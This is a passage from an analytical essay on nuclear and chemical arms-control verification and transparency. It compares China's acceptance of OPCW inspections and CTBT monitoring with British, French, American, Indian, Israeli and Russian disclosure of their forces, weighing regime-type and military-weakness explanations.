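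The OPCW checks these declarations through routine inspections. It chooses a plant and gives two to five days' notice, depending on the chemicals. Visits to most plants last no more than 24 hours. The host cannot refuse, but inspectors go only to declared sites and look only for evidence that a declaration is wrong.

Under the convention, any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including sites that the government may have failed to declare. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if at least 31 of its 41 members vote against the request within 12 hours. The host can then use "managed access" to limit what the inspectors see. It may cover equipment, remove papers, switch off computers, let inspectors into only a random selection of rooms, and restrict the analysis of samples to a search for banned chemicals. It must also make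 every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden does not violate the convention. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how a government with something to hide would behave during one.

### What China wanted from the convention

During the negotiations, China objected that a rival could use challenge inspections to look at military sites unrelated to chemical weapons. It wanted the Executive Council to approve each request before inspectors could go. Under the final text, an inspection goes ahead unless the council stops it, but managed access met part of China's concern.

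The United States came to share that concern. In 1984 it proposed inspections almost anywhere at short notice, but in 1991 it joined Britain, Australia and Japan in proposing a weaker version that would let a host keep inspectors out of its most sensitive places. The United States, the strongest military power, and China, a much weaker one, therefore both wanted to protect secrets unrelated to the treaty.

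China also had its own reason to join the convention, which requires a state that abandoned chemical weapons on another country's land to pay to destroy them. Japanese forces buried or dumped such weapons in China at the end of the Second World War, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says they have been found at more than 120 locations. Japan was supposed to finish destroying them by 2007. According to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026), an article in the Global Times, a newspaper run by the Chinese Communist Party, Japan has missed four deadlines, may miss a fifth in 2027, and cut its budget for the work by 22 per cent this year.

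China wants more international oversight of this work. The Global Times article *OPCW's visit to China offers an objective view* describes a tour of three sites in Jilin province by the OPCW's director-general and senior diplomats in late summer 2026. It was the seventh such visit at China's invitation since 2013. The visitors saw evidence of Japan's slow progress and learned nothing useful about Chinese forces.

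Staying out would also have had a commercial cost. From 2000 the convention barred members from trading some chemicals with countries that had not joined, and China had a large and growing chemical industry.

### What China declared, and who has checked

China and the United States both ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention on 25 April 1997, four days before it took effect. For years China had told other governments that it neither made nor possessed chemical weapons. It now declared that it had once run a small weapons programme, since dismantled, and identified former production facilities. The declaration revealed a military programme, but information about weapons that no longer existed was of little use to an attacker.

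China had received 710 OPCW inspections by March 2025, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). A year later, China's ambassador to the organisation reported more than 540 inspections of industrial sites alone, which he said had left "zero outstanding issue" (Shen, 2026, *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo, Head of the Chinese Delegation*). Most of the other inspections were presumably at sites connected with Japan's abandoned weapons. In its 2025 white paper, reprinted by China Daily, the government claims that China has more declared industrial facilities and has received more inspections than any other member.

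These totals reflect the size of China's chemical industry more than its openness, since the OPCW decides where to send its inspectors. The burden is also light, averaging about 19 industrial visits a year. Even so, China has accepted these inspections for almost three decades, and a government that could not tolerate foreign inspectors on its territory would not have joined the treaty.

A clean record at declared plants does not show that a state is complying elsewhere. In several annual reports from 2021 onwards, the US State Department said it could not certify that China was meeting its obligations, because of Chinese research on toxins and on drugs that could serve as weapons. Routine inspectors could not investigate that charge in an undeclared laboratory. The United States could have requested a challenge inspection to do so, but did not.

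China is less cooperative when the OPCW tries to do more than verify declarations. In 2018 a majority of members gave the organisation the power to name those responsible for chemical attacks, mainly because of the war in Syria. Shen says this exceeds what the convention allows. Another Chinese diplomat, quoted in China Daily (2025), complained that growing politicisation was threatening the OPCW's tradition of deciding by consensus. China pays over 20 per cent of the organisation's budget (Chinese delegation to the OPCW, 2025) but can still be outvoted. Its support for international inspection therefore depends partly on who decides what the inspectors may do.

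### Stations and inspections under the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans every nuclear explosion, however small. The CTBTO, an organisation in Vienna, is building a network of 337 facilities to detect violations. According to CAPSS (2026), an Indian research centre, the network will include 170 seismic stations to measure shock waves in the ground, 11 stations to detect sound under water, 60 to detect very low sounds in the air, and 80 to sample the air for radioactive material. The rest are laboratories. Every state that has signed the treaty can see the data.

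Only once the treaty is in force could a member request an on-site inspection when the data are ambiguous. A 51-member council would have 96 hours to decide on the request. Inspectors could search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, no more than 50 kilometres across, for 60 days, with a possible 70-day extension. The host could again use managed access.

China tried to make inspections under the test ban treaty hard to launch. The United States at first wanted them to go ahead unless the council voted to stop them, as under the chemical weapons convention. China wanted to require approval from two-thirds of the council. By the summer of 1996 the draft treaty required a simple majority, which China would not accept. The two governments settled on 30 votes.

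| Rule for a council of 51 | Votes needed to start an inspection | Members who could prevent it by withholding their votes |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 26 | 26 |
| Compromise of August 1996 | 30 | 22 |
| Two-thirds, as China wanted | 34 | 18 |

The test ban's voting rule differs from the chemical convention's by more than the gap between 26 and 34 votes. Under the chemical convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the council's 41 members vote to stop it, so 11 sympathetic members are enough. Under the test ban, the state requesting an inspection has to persuade well over half the council within four days. China accepted the easier rule for a treaty that mainly concerns factories and fought for the harder one where inspectors might visit its nuclear test site.

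China also tried to limit what could justify a request. It objected to using other countries' own intelligence, and proposed adding satellites and detectors of electromagnetic pulses to the international network. The United States had advanced satellites and a worldwide set of seismometers, while China had far less, so relying on national intelligence would have made it much easier for Washington to accuse Beijing than for Beijing to accuse Washington. The final text permits evidence from technical collection but not from spying.

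China had recent grounds for distrusting American intelligence. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China agreed to a search in a Saudi port with American advisers present, and the searchers did not find the chemicals.

### Signing without ratifying

China carried out six nuclear tests during the test ban talks, the last on 29 July 1996. It then announced a moratorium, and on 24 September it became the second country to sign the treaty, after the United States. By then China had conducted 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000.

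The ban therefore risked making China's inferiority permanent. Li Bin, who joined the Chinese delegation in 1996, writes in his introduction to Li and Zhao's collection that Chinese thinking about security gives great weight to "technical lagging", the danger that another country will master a military technology that China has not. A government with that fear gave up a lot by signing, even if it had already finished its most urgent tests.

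China has not ratified the treaty in the 30 years since. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it. AP's *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning to US* (2026) reports that nine have not, including the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. If China alone ratified, the other eight would still keep the treaty from taking effect and inspectors could not go to China, so fear of an early inspection is a poor explanation for the delay. China more probably wants to keep the option of testing if the United States does, or to avoid giving up a bargaining chip. Robert Floyd, who heads the CTBTO, has suggested that the United States, China and Russia ratify together.

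China's part of the monitoring network has grown slowly. The South China Morning Post reported that China agreed in 2013 to start sending data to the CTBTO in Vienna, after the organisation's then head met a senior Chinese defence official. The CTBTO certified its first Chinese station in December 2016, more than 20 years after China signed the treaty (CTBTO, *First station certified in China*, 2016). According to the CTBTO's *Country Profiles*, six of China's 12 facilities are certified, four more are installed, one is under construction and one is planned. Global Times' *China safeguards intl nuclear disarmament and non-proliferation regime* (2025) reports that China has begun the certification process for two of the installed stations. Russia has completed all 32 of its facilities, so a closed political system does not by itself prevent a country from finishing the work.

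### Missing data and the 2020 allegation

In an April 2020 report quoted in The Diplomat's *What's Behind US Concerns About Possible Chinese Nuclear Testing* (2020), the State Department accused China of "frequently blocking" data from its stations. *U.S. Makes Noncompliance Charges* (Kimball, 2020) reports a different account from a CTBTO spokeswoman, who said that all the certified stations stopped transmitting in 2018, after the certification process ended, and resumed in August 2019, once the organisation and the Chinese operators had agreed on contracts for running them.

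Kimball treats the interruption as a normal part of the process. The contracts explain how it happened, but not why the parties took so long to agree. The Chinese government could also influence the flow of data, because data from the two main seismic stations reach Vienna through a national centre in Beijing (CTBTO, *Four more IMS stations certified in China*, 2017). There is too little evidence to conclude that China cut off the data to hide something.

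The United States made a more serious charge in February 2026, when it said that China had conducted a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to muffle it by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China called the accusation groundless. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that NORSAR, a Norwegian seismology foundation, found a small signal from around Lop Nur, China's test site, but could not confirm or refute that it was a nuclear test. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and the signals were far below that level.

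An on-site inspection might settle the matter, but neither the accuser nor the accused has ratified the treaty that provides for one. Floyd (2026), in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO*, gives estimated locations for two small events that occurred 12 seconds and about 59 kilometres apart. Even if an inspection were possible, a single inspection area could not include both, because the treaty limits it to 50 kilometres across. Location estimates for such weak signals are also rough, which would make the area harder to choose.

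### The United States under the same treaties

The United States declared a very large stockpile of chemical weapons and destroyed it under OPCW inspection, finishing in July 2023. Those inspections were much more intrusive than the ones China has accepted, but the United States has been more guarded about everything else.

The law that the US Congress passed in 1998 to implement the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that he decides may threaten national security. The convention contains no such right. The law also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories outside the United States, though the OPCW relies on a network of laboratories in several countries so that no government has to trust another's analysis. The United States submitted its declarations about civilian industry around three years late, so its companies received no routine inspections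 until 2000.

These limits came from institutions that should favour disclosure if the regime explanation is right. Legislators wanted to protect national security, and companies their trade secrets. Under the same law, inspectors need a warrant if a plant's owner refuses them entry, because the American constitution protects private property from unreasonable searches. A Chinese chemical company has much less power to resist its government, so one-party rule can make routine inspections easier to arrange.

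The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty in October 1999 by 51 to 48, far short of the two-thirds majority needed to approve it. Opponents doubted that the treaty's monitoring network could detect small tests and that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. The United States still hosts more of that network than any other country. But like China, it has not ratified the treaty, even though it has a different political system and a much larger arsenal.

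Outsiders know more about why the United States has not ratified the test ban treaty than about why China has not. US senators debated the treaty in public, and each one's vote is on record. China's legislature has had the treaty before it for more than two decades but has held no comparable debate, so foreigners have to guess why the leadership has not let it vote.

### Whether China learned or adapted

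Until the late 1970s, China dismissed most arms control as a superpower trick. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston has studied why it later joined such agreements. In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996) he distinguishes two kinds of change. A government learns when it comes to believe that limits on its own weapons can make it safer. It adapts when it keeps its old beliefs but changes its behaviour because circumstances have made the old behaviour harmful to its interests. Johnston concluded that China had mostly adapted. Its experts and diplomats knew far more about arms control than before, but he found little sign that its leaders had stopped relying on military power or seeing other countries as threats. China tended to support agreements that restricted others more than itself.

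The test ban is a difficult case for that account because it did restrict China. In *Social States* (2008), Johnston argues that China signed mainly to protect its standing. Nobody offered China a large reward for signing or threatened sanctions, and its nuclear weapons designers had reason to object. But almost every other government supported the ban, and China did not want to be blamed for wrecking it. Johnston calls this social influence, meaning that a government changes its behaviour to win approval or avoid disgrace without changing its mind about the issue.

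The timing only partly fits the argument that China signed the test ban treaty to protect its reputation. If China had cared only about its reputation, it would have stopped testing when negotiations began, as the United States already had. Instead, it accepted criticism for two and a half years while it finished its tests, and signed when a ban would restrict its military less. China probably signed for the sake of its reputation but timed the signing to suit its military needs.

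Events since then support Johnston's earlier conclusion. As far as routine inspectors can tell, China has kept its commitments under the chemical convention, but it has not offered similar openness about its warheads or missiles. Leaders who had learned to see openness as a source of security would probably have extended it to their nuclear forces.

### What separates acceptance from refusal

Whether China accepts monitoring seems to depend on what a rival could learn from it, who controls it, whether rivals accept the same monitoring, and what China would lose by refusing.

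| Monitoring | What a rival could learn | Who controls it | Do rivals accept the same? | Cost of refusing | China's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine visits to chemical plants | Little of military value | OPCW | Yes | Lost trade and standing | Accepts |
| Visits to Japanese abandoned weapons | Nothing about Chinese forces | OPCW | Does not apply | Less pressure on Japan | Asks for more |
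| Chemical challenge inspections | Possibly a great deal | OPCW, at a rival's request | Yes, but US law allows a veto | Lost trade and standing | Accepted after seeking limits |
| Test ban stations | Whether an explosion took place | CTBTO, with Chinese operators | Yes | Criticism | Accepts, slowly |
| Test ban on-site inspections | Activity at a nuclear test site | CTBTO, at a rival's request | Not while the US stays out | Small while the US stays out | Signed but has not ratified |
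| Publication of a warhead total | The size of the arsenal | China | The US has done so in some years | Suspicion | Refuses |

China's resistance to inspection varied most clearly with the military value of what inspectors might see. Both treaties use international inspectors and apply the same rules to all members, yet China sought much tighter control over inspections of nuclear sites than over visits to factories, as the weakness explanation predicts.

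Reciprocity and reputation are harder to tell apart. In 1996 the other nuclear powers were signing the test ban, and staying out would have isolated China. After the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, China could delay ratification without being isolated. The text of the treaty had not changed, but waiting now seemed fairer to China and was less embarrassing. Reciprocity is not enough to produce openness, because China did not publish its warhead total when the United States did.

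China, a one-party state, has admitted foreign inspectors to its chemical plants for almost 30 years. This contradicts the broad version of the regime explanation, which holds that closed political systems resist foreign inspectors of any kind. A narrower version, that such systems resist inspection of institutions that matter more to their rule, could still be right. Inspections of chemical plants do not test it, because the plants hold few secrets that could embarrass the party or the armed forces.

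The weakness explanation accounts better for where China accepts inspection, but it does not explain why China signed a test ban that favoured countries that had already conducted more tests. It also does not explain why the United States, while it was the strongest military power in the world, wrote a veto over inspections into its own law and rejected the test ban.

It may soon become clearer whether international control matters in its own right. According to Kommersant's *WSJ* (2026), which summarises a September Wall Street Journal report, American officials have been asking China in quiet talks to accept radiation and seismic sensors in addition to the treaty's network, so that the United States could look for small tests itself. China already hosts instruments of both kinds for the CTBTO. If it refused an American seismometer but accepted an international one at the same place, it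 would be objecting to its rival rather than to the measurement. But a sensor close to Lop Nur would reveal more than a distant station, so a refusal would be informative only if Washington had also offered to let the CTBTO run the new instruments.

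## Britain and France: small nuclear arsenals in democracies

China's secrecy fits both explanations, but Britain and France can help separate them. They are democracies, and each has fewer than half as many nuclear weapons as China. Both governments would be expected to hide their numbers if small arsenals need secrecy, and to publish them if democratic institutions force disclosure. Both published their numbers for more than a decade, but Britain withdrew some of its figures in 2021, and France withdrew all of its figures in 2026.

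### British figures since 1998

Britain first disclosed details of its arsenal in its 1998 defence review. According to the UK government's *Draft national report pursuant to actions 20 and 21* (2025), written for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain also declared its total stock of fissile material that year. It placed the part it no longer needed for defence under international safeguards. Later reviews added a ceiling for the whole stockpile, as Hartwell and Spilman (2026) describe in *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT Review Conference*.

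| Year | Whole stockpile | Operationally available warheads | On each submarine at sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Not published | Fewer than 200 | 48 warheads |
| 2010 | No more than 225, falling to 180 by the mid-2020s | Fewer than 160, falling to 120 | Falling to 40 warheads and 8 missiles |
| 2015 | Same target | 120 | 40 warheads and 8 missiles |
| 2021 | No more than 260 | Withheld | Withheld |
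| 2025 | No more than 260 | Withheld | Withheld |

SIPRI judges that Britain's inventory stayed at about 225 warheads from 2010 to 2020, although the government had said it would cut to 180. This broke no promise, because the deadline was still some years off. But the official figures gave a ceiling rather than a count, so nobody could have told from them that the total was not falling.

In March 2021 the British government raised the ceiling on its nuclear stockpile to 260 warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *British Defense Review Ends Nuclear Reductions Era* (2021), this made Britain the first Western nuclear state to increase its stockpile since the Cold War. The government also stopped publishing its limits on operational warheads and on what each submarine carries. *Going Ballistic*, from the London defence institute RUSI, called this change just as important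 as the new ceiling. The government's *Integrated Review of Security, Defence, Development and Foreign Policy 2021* (2021) argued that ambiguity "complicates the calculations of potential aggressors" and makes a state seeking a first-strike advantage less likely to launch a nuclear attack. Wu Riqiang gives much the same account of how uncertainty protects China.

Two writers for BASIC, a British think tank, interpreted the change differently. One thought it gave defence planners the "wiggle room" that other nuclear states enjoy. The other called it a "veil of secrecy" that would let the government change its policy without publicity. Both may be right, since the same secrecy could give planners flexibility and hide their decisions from the public.

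The British government still describes itself as transparent. In its 2025 draft report, it promised to keep publishing its limit of 260 warheads and complained that other nuclear states' lack of transparency "threatens international security". In the *UK National Report for the 11th Review Conference* (2026), published on 26 February, it said it hoped for agreement on how to strengthen transparency. France stopped publishing its warhead numbers four days later.

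### What Macron said

French presidents traditionally give one major speech on nuclear weapons each term, and these speeches have been a main source of official figures. In 2008 Nicolas Sarkozy announced that France would have fewer than 300 warheads, half its Cold War maximum. In 2015 François Hollande said France had 300 warheads, three sets of 16 submarine-launched missiles and 54 air-launched missiles.

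In 2008 and 2009 France also took foreign diplomats, independent experts and journalists to Pierrelatte and Marcoule, where it was dismantling the plants that had made its bomb material. Like China's declaration of its former chemical weapons plants, these visits revealed little that an attacker could use. But outsiders could see from them that France now has to make any new warheads from material it already owns.

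On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron said at Île Longue, the base of France's missile submarines, that he had ordered an increase in the number of warheads (Macron 2026, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*). He immediately added, "nous ne communiquerons plus sur les chiffres de notre arsenal nucléaire" ("we will no longer communicate on the figures of our nuclear arsenal"). He said that France had sometimes done so in the past and was stopping to cut short any speculation. He set no end date and made no exception for disclosing a ceiling.

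The stated purpose is odd, because an increase of unknown size invites more speculation than a known one. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, suggests two better reasons for secrecy. It makes an adversary allow for a range of possible numbers, and it leaves France more room to bargain if arms control talks ever begin. She also thinks France has given up a moral advantage over more secretive states.

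*La dissuasion nucléaire française*, an official brochure from the French Ministry for the Armed Forces, presents the decision as narrow. It says France remains committed to "adequate" transparency about doctrine, organisation, capabilities and modernisation, and wants other nuclear states to be more open. Fayet agrees that the main transparency efforts continue, through dialogues and visits, but she also found the speech vaguer about doctrine than earlier ones. Macron left out the statement that France would aim at an enemy's "centres of power", which almost every presidential speech on the subject since 2001 had included.

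### Why a submarine force can afford to publish a total

Britain and France each have four missile submarines and keep at least one at sea at all times. A surprise attack might destroy the submarines in port and every warhead in storage, but the attacker would still have to find the one on patrol. Suppose Britain has 40 warheads at sea. Those 40 would survive a successful attack on everything else whether Britain had 260 warheads in total or only 100. If the attacker has a 5 per cent chance of finding the submarine, it has a 5 per cent chance of disarming Britain in either case, and knowing the total does not improve its chances.

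Publishing the total would endanger a force of 20 missiles in silos, because an attacker would then know when it had found them all. A weak state therefore has a much better reason to hide its total if its weapons are vulnerable than if they are merely few.

The number of warheads on the submarine is more useful to an adversary, especially one with missile defences. If a submarine carries 40 warheads and the defences can stop 30, 10 get through. If the adversary cannot tell whether the submarine carries 40 or 60, it has to allow for 30 getting through. The Arms Control Association reports that Ben Wallace, then Britain's defence secretary, cited Russian investment in missile defence when he explained the 2021 changes. Britain withheld the number of warheads on the submarine but continued to publish a figure that would not help a defender. This fits the weakness explanation well if weakness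 means the risk that too few warheads would reach their targets.

France's total revealed more than Britain's because Hollande had also published the number of missiles. Subtracting 54 aircraft missiles with one warhead each from 300 leaves 246 warheads for 48 submarine missiles, or about five per missile. Fayet thinks France may put some of its new warheads on these submarine missiles, in which case a new total would have let Russia recalculate the number per missile. So France had some military reason to stop giving an exact figure. But it also chose not to give a loose ceiling, such as 400, which would have protected the same information.

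### Disclosure during cuts and secrecy during growth

Submarines and democracy made disclosure possible but do not explain its timing. Britain has had a missile submarine on patrol since 1969 and France since 1972, and both have been democracies throughout. Yet they published little about the size of their arsenals until the 1990s, when relations with Russia had improved and both were cutting their forces.

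The British disclosures of 1998 and 2010 and the French one of 2008 all accompanied reductions for which the government could claim credit. Britain's withdrawal of information in 2021 and France's in 2026 accompanied increases. The French increase in warheads was the first since 1992, according to CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech*. Khrushchev also published the size of the Soviet armed forces when he was reducing them, and China has stayed silent while its arsenal has tripled. A government's willingness to publish seems to depend partly on whether the number is rising or falling, whatever its political system. However, relations with Russia worsened over the same years, which could explain both the increases and the secrecy.

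One important difference from China is that the British and French governments disclosed their increases themselves. Britain announced its higher ceiling in a government document, and France announced its new warheads in a televised speech. Independent researchers revealed China's silo fields using satellite pictures.

France has also become more open with its allies. Last winter British officials watched an exercise by France's nuclear bomber force for the first time, and Macron offered visits to strategic sites as part of new cooperation with Germany. Seven other European countries, including Britain, have joined talks with France on deterrence. A government worried about Russia has good reason to tell its allies more while telling the world less. But this means French citizens no longer get the official figure either.

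### The argument from small numbers

Britain and France have long been reluctant to join arms control talks beyond the regular meetings of the five recognised nuclear powers. *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis of the Shenzhen summit by the European think tank ECFR, attributes this mainly to their small arsenals and compares the two countries with China, which wants the United States and Russia to cut their larger forces first. Russian officials have called for Britain and France to take part in any multilateral talks.

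If China's argument is sound, it applies even more strongly to Britain and France, whose combined arsenals are smaller than China's and less than a tenth the size of Russia's. Two democracies and a one-party state are therefore reluctant to accept limits for much the same reason, so China's political system is not needed to explain its reluctance.

A state can refuse limits on its arsenal and still disclose the arsenal's size. Between 2010 and 2021, Britain and France each published a figure for their whole stockpile, though only a ceiling, while staying out of negotiations between the larger powers. China could do the same. Britain and France also announce their missile launches in advance under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement that China has not joined.

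Neither country has permanently ruled out talks. Macron called for negotiations that would involve Russia and, if possible, the United States and China, and that could cover nuclear forces "on an equitable basis". He did not define an equitable basis, and China's phrase "when conditions are ripe" is equally vague.

### The American record since 2010

The United States is strong enough to publish its warhead totals without much risk, but it has done so irregularly. In 2010 the Obama administration announced that the country had possessed 5,113 warheads in September 2009, and released annual totals going back to 1962. The first Trump administration released the 2017 total, 3,822, after the Federation of American Scientists asked for it, as the group reported in *2017 Nuclear Stockpile Total Declassified*. The administration then refused to release new totals for three years.

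The Biden administration published a stockpile figure of 3,750 nuclear weapons in 2021, withheld the next figure, and published again in July 2024. The US Department of Energy's *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024) gives a total of 3,748 for September 2023, two fewer than in September 2020.

Neither American strength nor American democracy can explain these gaps, since the country remained strong and democratic throughout. Presidents of both parties withheld the number, and although citizens could request it, no law obliged the government to publish it. The Federation of American Scientists' *After Trump Secrecy, Biden Administration Restores US Nuclear Weapons Transparency* reports that Steven Aftergood, one of its researchers, requested the figure in March 2021 and had still received no official reply when the government published it in October.

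The gaps in US disclosure hid very little. The Federation of American Scientists' estimate in 2021 was only 50 warheads too high, and *United States Discloses Nuclear Warhead Numbers; Restores Nuclear Transparency* reports that the group's 2024 estimate was 40 too low. Both errors are a little over 1 per cent. Earlier official figures and public information on budgets and dismantling made such accuracy easier. Outside estimates for China, which has never published a total, are much less certain.

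Britain and France can benefit from the same effect for a while. Analysts can start from the last official figures and watch for new missiles, submarines and warhead production. France has announced no increase in its submarines or nuclear-capable aircraft, which limits what it could add. But the official figures become less reliable each year they are not updated.

### India and Israel

India tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and published a summary of its doctrine in 2003, promising not to use them first. Like China, it has announced its intentions but never said how many warheads it has. India is no longer a good example of a democracy by V-Dem's measure, but it was just as secretive about the number 20 years ago, when its score was about twice as high.

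India's military position is also closer to China's than to Britain's. India relies largely on land-based missiles and aircraft, has only begun to build up a missile submarine force, and has no nuclear-armed ally that has promised to defend it. China, one of its two nuclear rivals, has a much larger arsenal. Vulnerability therefore explains Indian secrecy better than regime type does.

Yet India does share some locations with its other rival, Pakistan. Since 1992 the two countries have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January, under an agreement not to attack them. The lists cover places such as reactors and fuel plants but not weapons, so each side can protect its facilities without making its missiles easier to find.

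Israel's secrecy is harder to explain. Israel scores slightly higher than the United States on the Liberal Democracy Index, and none of its neighbours has nuclear weapons, so the regime and weakness explanations both predict openness. Yet Israel does not even acknowledge its arsenal, which outsiders estimate at about 90 warheads. It says it will not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons to the Middle East. Its silence about the arsenal makes it easier for its neighbours to go without nuclear weapons, and spares the United States from having to choose between supporting an ally and opposing the spread of such weapons.

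Israel also shows that a democracy with a lively press can be open about most subjects but not about nuclear weapons. Its journalists must submit reports on the subject to a military censor, and they often attribute what they write to foreign sources. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, gave photographs and details of the programme to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Italy, and he spent 18 years in prison.

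### How much regime type explains

Allies reduce the danger of openness. Britain assigns its nuclear force to the defence of NATO, so even a country that destroyed all of it would have to fear about 3,700 American warheads. Knowing Britain's total therefore does little to make an attack on Britain safer for Russia. The British and American programmes are also closely linked. Defense News' *UK ratchets up nuclear spending, with new warhead and delivery planes* (2026) reports that Britain's next warhead, Astraea, will use the same re-entry body as a new American one.

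France takes no part in NATO's nuclear mission and relies less than Britain on American help. Macron's speech also reflected doubts about whether the United States would keep prioritising Europe's defence. France now publishes no warhead total, while Britain still publishes a ceiling, which is consistent with alliances mattering. Judging by democracy scores, France should be the more open of the two, since it scores higher. But two countries are too few to settle the question, and Britain withdrew its operational figures in 2021 even though its American alliance was intact.

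| State | Liberal Democracy Index, 2025 | Hard-to-find submarine always at sea | Nuclear-armed ally | Official warhead total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 | Yes | Yes | Published until 2026 |
| Britain | 0.69 | Yes | Yes | Ceiling only |
| Israel | 0.59 | Not known | No formal alliance | Never |
| United States | 0.57 | Yes | Yes | In some years |
| India | 0.26 | No | No | Never |
| China | 0.04 | Doubtful | No | Never |

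Among democracies with small nuclear arsenals, only Britain and France have published warhead totals, and only they have both strong alliances and submarines that an enemy cannot reliably find. Israel and India lack that combination and have not published totals, which suggests that democracy is not enough without it. This leaves less for regime type to explain than comparing Britain with China would imply.

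Regime type explains more about how open Britain and France are on nuclear matters other than the number of warheads. The British government has told the public that it will spend more than £63 billion on nuclear forces over four years, and in 2024 it published its fullest account of the programme. Its ministers answer questions in Parliament. A small British research group could estimate the likely power of the new warhead from public information. British Pugwash's *Summary of Meeting, 24 March* refers to proposals for greater openness that campaigners had sent to the chair of Parliament's defence committee. In France, the Assemblée nationale's defence committee held a hearing on Macron's speech within about a month.

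None of this has restored the missing figures. But it makes secrecy a public decision with a date and a stated reason, which critics can dispute and a later government can reverse, as the Biden administration did. China's silence did not begin with a comparable public decision, and no official in Beijing has had to defend it before an independent committee.

Like Britain and France, Russia sends missile submarines on patrol, but it lacks democratic institutions, which makes it a useful comparison. It has never published the size of its total stockpile. That favours the view that states resist transparency because of their regime, although for decades Russia gave the United States detailed figures under treaties while withholding them from the public.

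## Russia's withdrawal from military transparency after 2014

In the 1990s Russia let foreigners see far more of its armed forces than any Soviet government before Gorbachev's had, but it has since withdrawn most of that access. Over the same period its political system became more closed and its armed forces recovered from near collapse. The regime explanation therefore predicts that Russia would become more secretive, while the simplest version of the weakness explanation predicts that it would become more open.

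### What Russia accepted when it was weak

The Russian economy shrank by roughly 40 per cent in the 1990s, and in 1996 the army lost a war against separatists in Chechnya, a small region in the south. Russia nevertheless remained in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which NATO and the Soviet bloc had signed in 1990. The treaty limited tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each year, members reported what equipment their units had and where, and they admitted inspectors to check. Russia exceeded some limits around Chechnya but still supplied its data and let the inspectors in. Under a separate agreement, the Vienna Document, OSCE members also exchanged yearly data on their forces and military budgets, gave notice of large exercises, and could ask each other about unusual military activity.

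In 1992 Russia also signed the Open Skies Treaty, which revived Eisenhower's 1955 offer. Members could photograph each other's territory from unarmed aircraft. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance*, no government could declare any part of its territory off-limits.

From 1992 the United States paid Russia to dismantle missiles and to guard its nuclear weapons and materials better. American officials visited Russian bases and storage sites to check how Russia had spent the money, though Russia kept them out of the plants where it assembled warheads. Russia accepted the visits because it needed the money and neither government expected the other to attack. A state that hides because it is weak would have refused them. Once Russia could pay for the work itself, it wanted the Americans out. In 2012 it announced that it would not renew the main agreement,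 and in late 2014 it ended most of the remaining cooperation on guarding nuclear material.

Russia had already recovered much of its strength when it signed New START, the 2010 treaty on long-range nuclear forces. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023), the two countries exchanged databases of their forces and facilities every March and September, and notified each other when a missile or launcher moved or changed status. Each also had to accept 18 inspections a year, according to Ukrinform's *U.S. says Russia's suspension of new START treaty "invalid"*.

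### Conventional forces from 2007 to 2023

Russia's retreat began with the CFE Treaty, well before 2014. The treaty gave NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact equal limits, but the Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991 and most of its members later joined NATO. In 1999 the parties agreed to replace the bloc limits with national ones. NATO governments then refused to ratify the change until Russia withdrew its forces from separatist territories in Georgia and Moldova. Russia suspended the treaty in 2007, which ended its inspections and data exchanges. The Moscow Times (2023) reports that Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015 and the treaty itself on 7 November 2023.

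In *Statement by Mr. Konstantin Gavrilov*, Russia's chief delegate to the arms control talks in Vienna gave his government's reasons for leaving the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) (Gavrilov, 2023). He complained that NATO had got round the treaty's limits by expanding, and called Finland's accession "the last straw". He objected to the limits and hardly mentioned inspections. Russia may have ended CFE inspections mainly because they were part of a bargain it no longer thought fair.

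Russia remained in the Vienna Document but used its loopholes. The document normally requires states to announce large exercises six weeks ahead, but it exempts "snap" exercises, which are held without warning to the troops involved. Russia revived snap exercises in 2013 and held one with about 150,000 troops in February 2014, while other Russian forces were seizing Crimea. For a 2017 exercise with Belarus, it declared 12,700 troops, just under the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers from every member. NATO governments believed the number was far higher.

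Western governments proposed lower thresholds and fewer exemptions, but any change needs the agreement of all 57 members. Russia refused to negotiate changes while NATO was strengthening its forces near the Russian border. In December 2020, 43 members called for an update, according to an online encyclopedia's entry on the *Vienna Document*, but none was adopted.

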